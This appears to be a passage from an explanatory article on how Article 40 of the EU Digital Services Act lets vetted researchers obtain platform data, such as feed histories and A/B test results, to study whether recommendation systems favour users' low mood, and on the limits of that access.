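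Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets outside researchers apply for platforms' internal data. A national regulator vets the researchers and their project, then asks the platform for the data. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what platforms do about them. The platform can seek changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if providing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The data described in the Commission's detailed rules include histories of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests.

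With such data and mood reports from volunteers, researchers could run two of the tests described earlier. They could look for mood in the app's internal description of each user and check whether past A/B tests had selected for low mood.

Old A/B tests could also provide evidence of influence, because the platform has already assigned people to different rankings at random. These tests usually lack a measure of mood, but companies do run large surveys. In 2019, Meta surveyed 30,000 Instagram users about negative experiences. If a survey of that size had asked about mood, and its respondents happened to be split evenly between the two arms of a ranking test, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for the size of a trial. An academic team probably couldn't detect a difference that small in a trial of its own.

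As of early October 2026, researchers had been able to apply for this kind of access for less than a year, since 29 October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that are already public. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain these data.

Article 40 also doesn't let researchers order a platform to run a new experiment, and it is designed to give them access to data rather than managers' emails. A researcher might therefore use it to learn that a company's tests had favoured feeds that keep people in a low mood, but have no way to find out whether anyone at the company had noticed.
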